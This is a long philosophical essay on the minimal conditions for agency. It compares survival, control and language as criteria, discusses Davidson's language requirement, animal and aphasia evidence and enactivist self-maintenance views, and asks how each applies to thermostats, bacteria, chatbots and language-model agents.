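# What makes an artificial system an agent: survival, control and language

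## What the question asks and the cases that test it

In philosophy, an agent is a being with the capacity to act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity. People and dogs are agents, stones are not, and philosophers disagree about bacteria. The disagreement now has practical relevance because software that writes, plans and carries out long tasks is already called an "agent" by its makers and users. Some philosophers hold that only a creature with language can act. Others hold that any system that keeps itself going under threat of breakdown has agency, and still others that any system that steers its surroundings towards a goal does, whatever it is made of. The question is what minimum set of features makes something an agent, and whether an artificial system could have them.

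### Actions and events

In its broadest use, the word "act" can apply whenever one thing changes another, so a fire acts on the log it burns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* mentions this use in order to set it aside. Ants that build a nest, or a cat that stalks a bird, act in a sense in which the fire does not, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* opens with that contrast. Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the puzzle its classic form when he asked what remains if we subtract the fact that someone's arm goes up from the fact that he raises it. A sleeper's arm may go up because somebody tickles him, which is an event that happens to him, but much the same movement would be an action if he raised his arm to hail a taxi.

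Studying a movement more closely does not help much in deciding whether it is an action. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, compare a person who falls off a cliff with one who dives into the sea. Gravity and air resistance govern both bodies alike for almost the whole descent, and statistical measures of influence would hardly distinguish them. The difference lies in the split second at the edge when the diver's own muscles bring about the fall. Knowing where the energy comes from does not help much either. A gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind and steers with slight wing movements, yet it is flying somewhere. In a Parkinson's tremor, the patient's body supplies the energy and starts the movement, but nobody counts the tremor as something the patient does, because it serves no goal of hers.

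The tremor introduces the idea of a norm, a standard by which a system's activity can go well or badly. In *Situated Agency*, McGann (2014) writes, "Actions can succeed or fail, behaviour just is," using "behaviour" for any change that a system's own activity produces. A storm crossing the country behaves in this sense but does not act. A planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravitation, whereas a cat can miss the bird. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) says more generally that with agents, actions replace events, norms replace laws, and goals replace equilibria.

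### Why the word needs a definition first

Computer scientists have long used a looser definition. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook of artificial intelligence defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors such as motors. Other researchers of the period used stricter definitions. Maes required a system that tries to fulfil goals in a complex, changing environment. Beer required a body that pursues goals by its own actions over a long interaction with its surroundings. Franklin and Graesser reviewed many definitions and settled on a system that pursues its own agenda and acts so as to affect what it will sense later. Kauffman wrote of a system that can act on its own behalf.

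Barandiaran and colleagues collected these definitions and drew from them a description they hoped nobody would contest: an agent is a system that does something by itself according to certain goals or norms within a specific environment. They divide this into three conditions, which they call individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity. A smoke alarm passes Russell and Norvig's textbook test because it senses smoke and makes a noise. Under Barandiaran and colleagues' description, we must also ask whether the alarm does this by itself, and whether the standard it meets is in any sense its own or only the householder's.

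They complain that most older definitions rely on words as unclear as "agent". Hearing that agents sense, act and have goals is little help to someone who wonders whether a robot is an agent, because he doesn't know whether the robot really does these things. The problem is worse with software. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), a survey of the terminology, finds that people often call programs "agents" metaphorically because they resemble humans in their behaviour, and that researchers still dispute whether engineered systems could have full agency. People also readily see wants and beliefs where there are none, as psychologists showed decades ago with viewers of moving animated objects, so the impression that a chatbot wants something is weak evidence that it does. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) therefore starts with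 a theoretical model of an agent, which it offers as a threshold for artificial systems.

Philosophers also disagree about what sort of fact a definition of agency should capture. On the instrumentalist view associated with Daniel Dennett, it is right to describe a system in terms of beliefs and goals whenever doing so yields successful predictions. A chess program easily meets this test, because anyone who assumes that it wants to keep its queen will predict many of its moves. Realists also require the right internal states, so they cannot tell from the program's moves alone whether it is an agent. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), the philosopher Samir Okasha similarly distinguishes the claim that organisms are agents from the claim that they act as if they were.

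Some biologists and philosophers doubt that the concept of agency is useful below the level of human beings. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) argue that talk of agency in all organisms has no empirical support as a research programme, and that established biology already explains the phenomena better. DiFrisco adds in the Quanta Magazine essay that the vocabulary comes from dealings between persons, with their intentions, beliefs and deliberation, and that nobody has shown how to apply it to a bacterium. Sonia Sultan, a biologist whose work they criticise, replies that by agency she means a physical capacity without conscious desire or intention, and that its presence across life is a testable hypothesis. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell worries instead that fixed criteria encourage all-or-none verdicts, since he does not think agency is all-or-none. His caution seems right,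 but judging degrees of agency still requires a scale, and choosing one amounts to defining agency.

Philosophers of action have mostly started from intentional human action, in which a person acts for reasons supplied by her beliefs and desires. Donald Davidson held that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires. Pacherie (2026) observes in *Agency* that starting from intentional human action makes it hard to say anything positive about simpler forms of agency. Starting from bacteria instead risks producing a notion of agency too thin to interest anyone who asks about human action.

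Some writers call the simplest forms "proto-agency", a term with no settled meaning. *A Matter of Time* (2026) applies it to chemistry from before the first cells: a loop of reactions that maintains some of the conditions of its own continuation but lacks explicit sensing and response, and so is "not yet an agent". *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency* (2025) considers a less demanding condition, a kind of self-determination that exists when a system's present state influences its next state more than the environment does. The paper treats this as necessary but not sufficient for agency, and illustrates the point with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Moreno, in *On Minimal Autonomous Agency*, notes that even "minimal agency" can mean either the simplest known agent or the simplest possible one. Here, proto-agency means the simplest organisation that counts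 as agency or leads to it.

Whether a system is an agent is a separate question from whether it is intelligent (skilled at solving problems), is conscious (has experiences) or has moral status (has interests that others ought to respect for its own sake). *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) gives bacteria and the Venus flytrap as systems whose internal state and biological objectives organise their behaviour, without implying that they are clever or aware. Conversely, a program might solve hard problems on request but do nothing by itself. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) treats software agents built on language models as the strongest case for wellbeing in existing AI systems, so agency may well matter to what people owe to machines. But even if a system acts, it takes a separate argument to show that its life can go well or badly for it.

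### Survival as cause, survival as essence, and control

Discussions of survival and agency tend to conflate two claims. The causal claim is that survival pressure makes agency appear, because some systems that must keep themselves going or perish will come to do things for themselves. The constitutive claim is that agency consists in self-maintenance, meaning activity by which a system helps to preserve the organisation that produces that activity. The same distinction arises for autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Andrea Westlund's point that other people may be causally necessary for someone to become autonomous even if autonomy itself does not consist in any relation to others.

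The essay in Quanta Magazine has examples of both claims. Its author writes that evolution builds entities that try to do things, which is a claim about where trying comes from and leaves open what it is. Sultan and two colleagues make the constitutive claim when they define agency as a living system's capacity to take part in its own persistence by regulating its structures and activities. So do Barandiaran and colleagues, whose definition derives an agent's norms from its own viability conditions, the range of conditions within which it can continue to exist. They draw on the enactive school of cognitive science, which holds that a system at risk of disintegration cannot be indifferent to its surroundings and therefore needs to act. *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency* reports the main doubt about this reasoning. More mechanistically minded critics think the physical fact that a system may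 fall apart does not justify the conclusion that anything matters to it.

The causal and constitutive claims can lead to different conclusions about the same system, as two imaginary cases show. Suppose engineers breed a robot's control program over thousands of generations, in which robots that run out of charge leave no copies, and then permanently connect the most successful robot to mains power. Survival pressure produced its skills, but nothing it now does keeps it running. Now suppose chemists assemble, from bottled ingredients, a cell that feeds and repairs itself, although it has no ancestors that struggled to survive. Someone who accepts only the causal claim can count the robot as an agent, but anyone who accepts the constitutive claim has to deny that it is one, and has good reason to consider whether the cell is.

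The two claims also call for different evidence. Experimenters can test the causal claim if they vary the pressure to survive and measure agency by something other than survival. If they count a system as an agent because it stays alive, pressure to stay alive will produce agents by definition, and they will learn nothing from the experiment. Experiments can inform the question of what agency consists in but cannot settle it, because experimenters need some idea of what counts as agency before they begin.

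Survival is also distinct from control, the power to bring about one outcome in the surroundings rather than another. (Some researchers measure a related quantity, called empowerment, in bits.) A newborn kitten survives because its mother keeps it warm by drawing it close, so the control is the mother's. A car's cruise control holds a set speed against hills and wind, but its continued existence doesn't depend on whether it succeeds.

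Survival and control mostly occur together in living bodies. Homeostasis keeps internal variables, such as body temperature or blood sugar, near healthy values. For example, people sweat when they overheat and shiver when they get cold. A forum essay, *Does robust agency require a self?*, argues that goals, or desired states, have to come from somewhere, and that in organisms they come from homeostatic drives.

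Artificial learners usually get their goals from a designer. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. A chess program might receive +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but it does not need the points the way a body needs warmth. Homeostatic reinforcement learning connects reward to bodily need by making the reward depend on whether an internal variable moves back towards its healthy value.

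### Five test cases

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a set value and switches the heating on or off. It is about the simplest case of feedback control, and it meets the textbook definition of an agent. Whoever turned the dial chose the set value, and the thermostat is no worse off if the room freezes, unless the frost damages it. Anyone who thinks that controlling an environment is enough for agency must either accept that a thermostat is an agent or explain what more sophisticated controllers have that it lacks.

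A candle flame has the opposite profile. Its heat melts the wax, the wick draws the liquid up, the heat vaporises it, and the vapour burns and gives off more heat. Hot gas rises from the flame, and fresh air flows in below. The flame thus helps maintain the conditions it depends on, and it goes out if the process stops. But it cannot detect that the wax is running low and respond. This makes it a difficult case for accounts that base agency on self-maintenance.

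The third case is a bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient. It moves by rotating its flagella, long filaments that work like propellers. The bacterium swims fairly straight when they turn one way, and tumbles and sets off in a new direction when they reverse. If the concentration of sugar is rising, it tumbles less often, so over many short runs it drifts towards the richer region. As Barandiaran and colleagues remark, the bacterium has access only to a sequence of stronger and weaker concentrations, not to its own position in space. In the version they use, the cell's metabolism also regulates the swimming, and the swimming keeps the metabolism supplied. The bacterium therefore combines survival with control, without language or a nervous system.

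The chatbot uses language but has no bodily needs. It is built on a language model, a neural network (a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers) that developers train to continue text. The network computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, given the text so far. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Developers then train the network further, in part by reinforcement learning, to give helpful answers. These answers can contain reasons, promises and statements about what the speaker wants. Between messages, the model computes nothing for that conversation, and a bad answer does not use up anything the model needs to run.

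The last case is a language-model agent that works for hours with tools. Software gives a language model a task and a record of what has happened so far, and the model produces text that names a next step, such as a web search, a change to a file or a program to run. The software carries out the step, adds the result to the record and calls the model again, repeating this loop until the work is done or somebody stops it. *AI Wellbeing* describes agents of this kind that keep files of their beliefs, desires, plans and observations in ordinary sentences, which is close to how people commonly explain one another's conduct. Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLife*, use language-model agents with persistent memory as material for artificial life, the attempt to produce life-like behaviour in artificial systems. The same trained network can be used in both the chatbot and the long-running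 agent. If only the second is an agent in the philosophical sense, what makes it one must be the loop, the memory and the tools, or what they allow the network to do.

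## The view that agency requires language

The case that only speakers can act is mostly Donald Davidson's. He built it up over several essays, beginning with human action and coming later to the minds of animals. In outline it has four premises:

1. Someone acts only if something he does is intentional under some description.
2. Doing something intentionally takes beliefs and desires.
3. Having any belief takes a grasp of the difference between true and false belief.
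4. Only a creature that shares a language with others has that grasp.

If all four premises are true, a cat stalking a bird is not acting, and neither is a week-old baby. Most people will want to resist that conclusion, and they can challenge the premises at several points.

### Acting under a description

Suppose a man spills his coffee. He may do it on purpose. He may think the cup holds tea and mean to spill that, in which case spilling the coffee is still his action, though not an intentional one. Or somebody may jog his hand, in which case the spill merely happens to him, although it is still correct English to say that he spilled his coffee. Davidson argued that the first two cases have in common that the man intentionally empties the cup. People can describe one event in many ways, and on Davidson's account a person is its agent if he did it intentionally under at least one true description.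 This account handles mistakes well. A naval officer who torpedoes the Bismarck, believing it is the Tirpitz, has sunk the Bismarck by his own action. Misreading a sign is also something a person does, because it is a failed attempt to read, even though nobody can misread a sign on purpose.

On this account, acting requires an intention. Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the curtain, but he does not intentionally kill Polonius, because he does not know that the man is Polonius. Whether the killing is intentional under a given description depends on how Hamlet thinks of what he is doing. A creature that cannot think about its own movements therefore has no intentions and, by this standard, never acts.

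The second premise is that intentions are made up of desires and beliefs. Ludwig points out in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity* that when we say a driver stepped on the brake to stop the car, we assume he wanted the car to stop and thought that braking would stop it. Davidson held that every action has a desire and a belief of this kind behind it. Ludwig mentions the objection that people do some things for their own sake, so they need no belief about what the action will lead to. Someone who whistles on the way home may expect nothing to come of it. But the whistler still wants to whistle, so the objection weakens the premise without defeating it.

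### The dog and the oak tree

Beliefs and desires are propositional attitudes, mental states directed at a statement, such as believing *that* the shop is open or wanting it to be the case *that* it is. Davidson's *Rational Animals* asks whether animals have any, using a story from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases the neighbour's cat, which runs at an oak tree but swerves at the last moment and disappears up a maple. The dog misses the swerve, rears up against the oak and barks into its branches. Anyone watching would say the dog thinks that the cat went up that oak tree, and Malcolm held that they would almost surely be right.

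Davidson asks which belief this is. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and it may be the tree the cat climbed last time. A person can believe that the cat went up that oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree in sight, because she may not know the tree's age. This sensitivity to wording is one of the marks of a propositional attitude. A question or two will usually show which of these beliefs a person holds, but it is hard even to say what the difference between them would be for the dog.

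Davidson argues that even if the words "that oak tree" are ours and only point out what the dog's belief is about, the dog must still pick out the tree somehow. If the dog thinks of it as a tree, he presumably has some general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, have leaves or needles, and burn. He need not have any particular set of these beliefs, but without a good many of them there is no reason to call his state a belief about a tree. The same goes for beliefs about the cat. Philosophers call this dependence of each belief on many others holism. As Ludwig sets out the argument from holism, beliefs come only in dense networks, only a rich pattern of behaviour could justify ascribing such a network, and only speech makes the pattern rich enough. Ludwig finds the weakness in the claim about speech, and Davidson himself granted that considerations like these suggest only that there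 can't be *much* thought without language.

The obvious evidence that dogs have beliefs and desires is that attributing them explains and often predicts what dogs do, and we have no practical alternative. Davidson replies that someone who knows no engineering may likewise have no better explanation of a heat-seeking missile's path than that it wants to destroy the aeroplane and believes that turning left will help. This observer may be justified in thinking so but is wrong, because the missile's movements are explained by what its designers wanted and believed. Davidson concedes that animals behave far more like us than missiles do, and that we often have no better explanation of their behaviour than one that appeals to beliefs. He therefore needs to explain what language provides that thought requires.

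In an earlier paper, Davidson (1975) uses the same example, with the dog chasing a squirrel. He contrasts it with a weaker intuition on the other side, that a speaker who can't find the right words may have no clear idea to express. The later argument requires more of language than a supply of words.

### Surprise and triangulation

Davidson argues from the nature of surprise that anyone who has beliefs must also have the concept of belief. If you believe there is a coin in your pocket, then empty it and find none, you are surprised. A loud noise can startle you even if you believed nothing beforehand, but surprise, as Davidson understands it, includes noticing that what you believed was false, which is a belief about a belief. He holds that having any beliefs requires having many, and that nobody could have that many without being open to surprises of this kind. He concludes that a thinker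 must be able to have a belief about whether another belief is correct, though not all thinking has to be self-conscious.

Davidson tests the idea on Arthur, a creature the philosopher Donald Weiss invented to show that thought does not need language. Arthur is a superdog from another planet who hatched alone on Earth and is watched through one-way mirrors. He heats a piece of unfamiliar metal, hammers it and finds that it will not bend. He paces, then sits motionless for fifteen minutes. Suddenly he jumps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Davidson agrees that if Arthur is surprised, he has beliefs. But he disputes Weiss's right to describe Arthur's movements in mental terms before settling whether Arthur can think.

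To have the concept of belief is to have the idea of a state that may be true or false, and so of a world that does not depend on what anyone believes. Davidson allows that a creature without this idea can tell colours and sounds apart, change its behaviour in ways that keep it alive, and extend old responses to new stimuli. But he thinks communication demonstrates a grasp of objective truth, because two people who disagree must be thinking about the same thing and must each suppose that there is a fact about it.

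Davidson explains the link through triangulation, in which surveyors find an object's distance by sighting it from both ends of a measured line. A man bolted to one spot would know the direction of many objects, but the question of how far away they were would have no meaning for him. Davidson suggests that the idea of objective truth similarly needs two points of view on one object, with language as the line between them. In the teaching notes *Donald Davidson*, Murphy illustrates this with monkeys that scream and climb a tree when they see a lion. One evening, in poor light, one monkey responds to a lion as if it were a gazelle. Another monkey sees both the lion and the wrong response. If the monkeys come to respond to each other's wrong responses, they have the beginnings of a way to say "that's not true". A lone monkey could make the same error and suffer for it, but on Davidson's view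 it could not think of it as an error.

Triangulation also determines what a thought is about. When a child learns to say "cat" as a cat walks in, the causes of her saying it include the light on her retina, the cat, and everything that brought the cat into the room. In a passage quoted by Couto (2022), Davidson says the relevant cause is the one that teacher and child both respond to. Here that is the cat, where their lines of sight cross, so the word is about the cat.

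Davidson offers no proof of the fourth premise and says he does not know how to show that nobody could arrive at the idea of objective truth except by communicating. He offers triangulation as an analogy instead, and adds that he has no idea how else one could arrive at it. Ludwig, in *Triangulation Triangulated*, argues that triangulation gives minimal help in explaining how thoughts and words get objective content. One difficulty appears when the monkeys are compared with a lone animal. Suppose the animal takes a distant shape for a gazelle, walks closer, sees a lion and runs. Its second view of the object has corrected the first. Davidson can object that a change of behaviour is not yet the recognition of an error. That seems right, but the same objection applies to the second monkey when it reacts to the first. If the company of another creature does not by itself supply the idea of a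 mistake, something else does, and the analogy leaves open what that is.

### Answering for what one does

Robert Brandom reaches a similar conclusion by starting from social practice. In *Making It Explicit* (1994) he describes talk as a game of giving and asking for reasons. A speaker who asserts something takes on a commitment, and if others challenge it, he has to show that he is entitled to it. Listeners keep track of what each speaker has committed himself to and what follows from it. A parrot that squawks "red" at red things may respond to colour as reliably as any person, but it does not treat its squawk as a reason for calling the thing coloured or against calling it green, so for Brandom it has claimed nothing. He treats action the same way. A woman who accepts that only an umbrella will keep her dry has a reason to open one, and in deciding to open it she takes on a commitment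 that others can ask her to justify; on this view, only those who can answer for their actions in this way are agents.

Brandom's account explains well why we hold one another, but not cats, responsible. It faces a problem as an account of action in general, because it starts from asserting, challenging and keeping score, which are already actions, without explaining what makes them actions. Ludwig makes the general point that having a language means being able to speak to others and understand them, which requires the ability to act, as opposed to merely moving or being moved.

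Davidson can accept this, because he thinks that agency, thought and language cannot exist without one another. But his view makes childhood awkward to explain. In the passage that Couto quotes, Davidson describes the early exchanges between child and teacher in purely causal terms. Each responds to the situation and to the other, until the child's responses become complex enough to count as thoughts. A child who tries out a new sound, looks at her mother and tries again would therefore not be acting for most of this period. Davidson allows for borderline cases, but the child still seems to learn to speak by acting.

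### Two meanings of "concept of belief"

The third and fourth premises both depend on the concept of belief. In *Davidson on Believers*, Roskies considers three meanings of "the concept of belief" and argues that no single meaning makes both premises true.

On the most demanding reading, having the concept of belief means having what psychologists call a "theory of mind". They often test for it with a story in which someone leaves a toy in a box and goes away, and someone else moves the toy. A child who says that the owner will look in the box understands that a person can act on a false belief. Most children pass the spoken version of this test only from about the age of four. It is fairly plausible that such a sophisticated understanding needs language. But then the third premise would imply that a talkative three-year-old who fails the test has no beliefs, including simple ones such as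 the belief that her shoes are in the hall.

At the other extreme, having the concept of belief might mean only having some sense that the world is independent of how one takes it to be. It is much easier to accept that any believer needs this, but much harder to see why it should need language. A dog that looks for his ball behind the sofa, doesn't find it and then looks under the table seems to have some sense that where the ball is doesn't depend on where he thought it was. Roskies also considers an intermediate reading, on which having the concept means being able to ascribe mental states to others, and argues that the evidence from child development and animal research counts against that version too.

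So the premises are all true only if the phrase changes its meaning between them, and then the conclusion doesn't follow. In *Davidson's Master Argument*, the central part of her paper, Roskies adds that triangulation gives no reason to prefer the demanding reading. Triangulation requires two creatures to interact, but it doesn't require either to understand beliefs as a psychologist does. Davidson's best reply is probably to accept the weaker reading and insist that the dog at the sofa merely changes its behavior. He would then have to say what else a creature without words could do to show that it had the idea, and if nothing could count, his test already requires language.

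Roskies also thinks that Davidson's general theory of mind should have made him more willing to ascribe beliefs to animals. As an interpretationist, he held that a creature has beliefs if ascribing them is the best way to make sense of its behaviour. He would not have denied beliefs to a person who stayed silent, and much of what animals do makes good sense in the same terms. Biologists find, for example, that animals looking for food often choose close to optimally. Even if speech is the best evidence of belief, Roskies argues, weaker evidence can still count, just as a rash is evidence of Lyme disease although some patients have no rash and most rashes have other causes. She concludes only that Davidson gives no sufficient reason to deny beliefs to creatures without language, which does not show that they have them. She also notes that work by Susan Carey, unpublished at the time, raised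 doubts about how to interpret some of the experiments that seem to support animal beliefs.

### Simple thoughts, or thoughts we cannot know

Glock's *Animals, Thoughts and Concepts* (2000) keeps more of Davidson's argument. Glock distinguishes lingualism, on which creatures without language have no thoughts, from mentalism, on which their thoughts differ from ours only in degree. He defends a position between the two, on which animals can have simple thoughts. He is not convinced that belief requires the concept of belief. He accepts that the points about wording, concepts and holism help show how far thought depends on language, but denies that any of them rules out simple thoughts. The words we use to describe a dog's thoughts have connections that go well beyond anything in the dog's behaviour, so the description never quite fits.

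The middle position, that animals without language can have simple thoughts, seems right about the dog and the oak tree. The dog has no use for the facts that the tree is an oak and the oldest one in sight. He does use the fact that the cat is *up there*, since he barks up the tree and not at the fence. Ludwig Wittgenstein, whom Glock counts among the defenders of the middle position, drew the line in a similar place. According to Murphy's notes, he remarked that a dog can expect his master to beat him but cannot expect his master to beat him tomorrow. A simple thought may be enough for agency. If the dog wants the cat and believes it is up there, he has a reason to do what he is doing, and the second premise requires little more.

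Couto proposes a different way to make Davidson's position easier to accept. She reads him as arguing only that nobody will ever be able to confirm that animals think, not that they don't. Her example is a dog, Fido, who wags his tail when his owner, the President of the United States, comes home. We can explain the wagging by the belief that his owner is home, that the President is home, or that the tallest man in the neighbourhood is in his official residence, and we cannot tell from anything Fido does which is right. Ascribing beliefs to Fido is useful, but that does not establish that he literally has them.

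Some of Davidson's wording supports Couto's proposal. In the passage she quotes, he says that we are not *justified* in attributing thoughts to a creature that doesn't communicate. *Rational Animals* is harder to read that way, because he states there that a creature cannot have a thought unless it has language, and he concludes that only communicators have rationality. His interpretationism also leaves little room for hidden thoughts, if whether a creature has beliefs depends on whether the best interpretation attributes some to it. Couto's proposal therefore seems strained as a reading of that essay. It is much more accurate as a statement of what his arguments could support, since the examples of the oak tree and of Fido's owner are about what we can tell. But a sceptic of this kind can say only that he doesn't know whether dogs act, so the view that agency requires language loses its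 main argument.

### Rats that press for a result

Experimenters can test whether a creature without language can act in order to bring about a result. A hungry rat learns to press a lever that delivers food. It may be pressing to get the food, or the food may have reinforced a habit of pressing at the sight of the lever. The two look the same to an observer. Adams and Dickinson (1981) distinguished them with a method now known as outcome devaluation.

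The experimenters gave rats two kinds of food pellet, one that the rats earned by pressing a lever and one that arrived regardless of what they did. They then removed the lever, let the rats eat one of the foods, and made them ill afterwards with injections of lithium chloride, until they refused it. Some rats were made ill after the earned food and others after the free food. Finally, the experimenters returned the lever, but pressing it no longer delivered anything. Rats that had come to refuse the earned food pressed less than rats that had come to refuse the free food.

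Since no food came during the test, the rats could not learn then that pressing now led to something nasty. They had to combine two things they had learned at different times, that pressing produced this food and that this food was no longer worth having. The sickness itself can't explain the difference between the groups, because both had been ill. Adams (1982) showed that long training changes the result. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less once the food lost its value, whereas rats that had made 500 kept pressing. So an animal can make the same movement for its result at one stage and out of habit at a later one, and this difference does not depend on language.

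Davidson could reply that none of this requires the rat to grasp that its expectations may be false, and that he had already allowed for learning that helps an animal feed itself. But the second premise seemed plausible because to act is to pursue something using information about how to get it, and the moderately trained rat does this. Anyone who still denies that the rat acts needs another reason, and the only one available is the disputed argument about the concept of belief.

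A very short program could pass this experiment, which limits its use for artificial systems. The program would store which button produces which item and, separately, how much each item is worth. When someone set an item's worth to zero, the program would stop pressing the button that produces it. If that program is not an agent, then sensitivity to the value of a result is not sufficient for agency, even if it distinguishes action from habit in a rat.

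### Reasoning after the loss of language

Aphasia is a loss of language through brain damage, most often from a stroke. Varley and Siegal (2000) studied a man, SA, who retained many single words but almost no grammar, in speech or in writing. He could still reason about causes, and he passed tests of understanding that another person had a false belief. Varley, Siegal and colleagues (2005) tested the arithmetic of three men with severe aphasia. The men could no longer tell apart sentences that differ only in who does what to whom, but they subtracted numbers in the right order and solved sums with brackets.

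Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) review findings of this kind in *Language Is Primarily a Tool for Communication Rather Than Thought*. They add brain imaging evidence that the areas that respond strongly to sentences respond little or not at all when people do arithmetic, solve logical problems or think about other people's minds. They also point out the reverse case, in which people have good language but impaired reasoning.

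These results are strong evidence against the old idea that thinking is silent speech. They are weaker evidence against Davidson, who also rejected that idea and did not hold that each thought needs a sentence to express it. He claimed that a thinker must have become a communicator, and every patient in these studies had spoken normally for decades before the injury. The cases show that an adult can go on reasoning with very little grammar, but aphasia in adults gives no evidence on whether someone who had never shared a language could have learned to reason in that way. The rats never had a language, so they are a more serious difficulty for Davidson, even though what they do is much simpler than arithmetic.

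### Minimal and reflective agency

A defender of this view can give up the claim that all agency requires language and still hold that language makes reflective agency possible. Minimal agency is pursuing a goal using some information about how to reach it. Reflective agency also requires being able to ask whether one's reasons for acting are good, compare them with other reasons, and change course because of the answer.

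Ludwig draws the corresponding distinction for rationality. Most philosophers now call a creature rational if it thinks and acts reasonably given its evidence and desires, whether or not it reflects on them. Rational reflection is a further ability. Ludwig uses this distinction to explain why earlier thinkers seemed to disagree so sharply about animals. Aristotle denied that animals have beliefs, but by belief he meant something like a conviction reached through persuasion, and animals cannot be persuaded by argument. More recently, Jonathan Bennett argued that rationality requires language because only linguistic behaviour can fit, or fail to fit, what is past or general. Ludwig points out that Bennett used "rationality" to mean whatever sets human beings apart.

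Much of what Davidson and Brandom say becomes plausible if the claim is limited to reflective agency. Reflective agency includes surprise at one's own error, in the full sense of thinking "I was wrong about that", and answering a challenge. Language lets a person state the principle she is acting on and hear from someone else that it is a bad one. It also lets her promise in March to do something in October. It is hard to imagine a creature doing either without language or something very like it. The dog at the foot of the oak is still trying to get the cat, even though he can do none of these things.

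### The five cases

On Davidson's original view, the thermostat, the candle flame and the bacterium are not agents. The thermostat is in the same position as the missile. It switches the heating on because its makers and the householder wanted a warm room. Nobody would think the flame has beliefs. The bacterium responds to its surroundings in ways that keep it fed, but Davidson says a creature can do this without entertaining any proposition.

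That leaves only the chatbot and the language-model agent as candidates, reversing the order in which most people would rank the five. Davidson declined to say whether a computer's origin is all that keeps it from being rational. On his account, the question is whether the system and another speaker respond together to things they can both encounter. A chatbot that works only with text never encounters the things its user talks about, such as a cat. An agent that edits a file, gets an error message and tries again is somewhat better placed, because its user can open the same file and tell it that it has misread the message. Brandom would ask whether either system takes on commitments or only produces the sentences people use to take them on. Philosophers disagree about whether any of this makes a language model an agent, and some would add that speech is the activity of a vulnerable body.

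On the narrower view, only reflective agency requires language. The bacterium, the thermostat and the flame must then be judged by some other test, since their lack of language is no reason to deny that they act. The chatbot's status becomes less certain. People reflect on things they are already doing for reasons, as when someone in the middle of an argument wonders whether she should go on with it. The chatbot can write out reasons for and against an action, but its command of language does not show whether it does anything for a reason, which is a question about minimal agency.

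## The view that agency begins with self-maintenance

Some philosophers and biologists think minimal agency begins with the needs a system must meet to survive. A bacterium, for example, cannot give a reason for swimming towards sugar, but it will die if it never finds any. On their view, a system has goals of its own when its activity keeps it in existence, because some of its possible actions will then sustain it and others will let it fall apart. This is the constitutive claim about survival, which concerns what agency is rather than how it first arose.

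### From Jonas to adaptivity

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in 1968 that every artefact gets its identity from the people who remember and use it. If carpenters replace a ship's planks one by one until none of the old wood remains, it is still the same ship because its owners and crew go on treating it as the same. A living cell replaces its own material and would remain one cell even if nobody were watching. In a passage that Barandiaran and colleagues quote, Jonas calls this kind of identity "owned by, not loaned to its subject". They add that not all identity can depend on an observer, because the observer is also an individual and would need another observer to pick it out, and so on without end.

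Jonas also pointed out that an organism, unlike a stone, lasts only as long as it keeps doing what its survival requires. He thought that greater freedom brings greater need, an idea that Barandiaran discusses using Jonas's phrase "needful freedom". For example, a hawk can search a whole valley for food but starves within weeks if it finds none, while some mosses can dry out for months and recover.

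In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described the same circular organisation in terms of cell chemistry, and called it autopoiesis, or self-production. The reactions inside a cell produce its membrane, and the membrane holds the reacting molecules together so that the reactions can continue. Varela later extended the idea to any network of processes that depend on one another to continue, and called such networks autonomous. Autopoiesis is then the biochemical form of autonomy, and other forms are possible (Tomczyk, 2024, *I Act Therefore I Live?*).

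Self-production alone is all or nothing. A cell might work only while it contains between 2 and 10 units of sugar. It produces itself in the same way at 8 units as it does at 3 and falling, until it reaches 2 and dies. Nothing in its organisation distinguishes the safe state from the dangerous one. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, therefore added a requirement he called adaptivity. An adaptive system detects that it is drifting towards the limits of its survival and changes something to turn back. At 3 units, the cell might switch to another nutrient or swim away. Di Paolo describes such an action as having phases, in which the system senses the bad trend, starts to respond, reverses the trend and stops responding.

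Adaptivity also shows why the threat of breakdown is not enough to make a system an agent. Stapleton and Froese (2015), in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, mention bacteria that live inside other cells and get everything they need from the host. These bacteria are precarious, because they would fall apart without constant self-production, but their surroundings are so stable that they have very little to do and can survive without moving to find anything.

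### Individuality

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde built their 2009 definition on these ideas. Their first condition, individuality, is meant to identify which thing is acting. An observer can draw a boundary almost anywhere. An office worker may regard her desk, lamp and computer as one system, her workplace, but only her use of them makes them a unit. Physical attachment is not enough either. Gravity holds the planets near the sun, and gears and screws hold a clock together, but which parts count as the clock depends on people's interest in telling the time. Barandiaran and colleagues think robots usually count as individuals only by these inadequate standards, because their parts form one moving body and the whole does something a designer wants.

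Barandiaran and colleagues' own criterion is that a set of processes forms an individual if each process depends on at least one other in the set and helps to make at least one other possible, so that any of them would run down in isolation. A plant's growth depends on sunlight, but the sun does not depend on the plant, so the sun belongs to the plant's environment. The criterion is less clear about a beaver's dam, which holds back the pond that protects the beaver and would fail without the beaver's repairs. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open whether things an agent maintains in this way are part of the agent.

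### Interactional asymmetry

The second condition, interactional asymmetry, is that the system itself must be the source of some of its interactions with its surroundings. A system and its surroundings always affect each other, so without this condition, being blown off a wall would count as an action just as jumping off it does.

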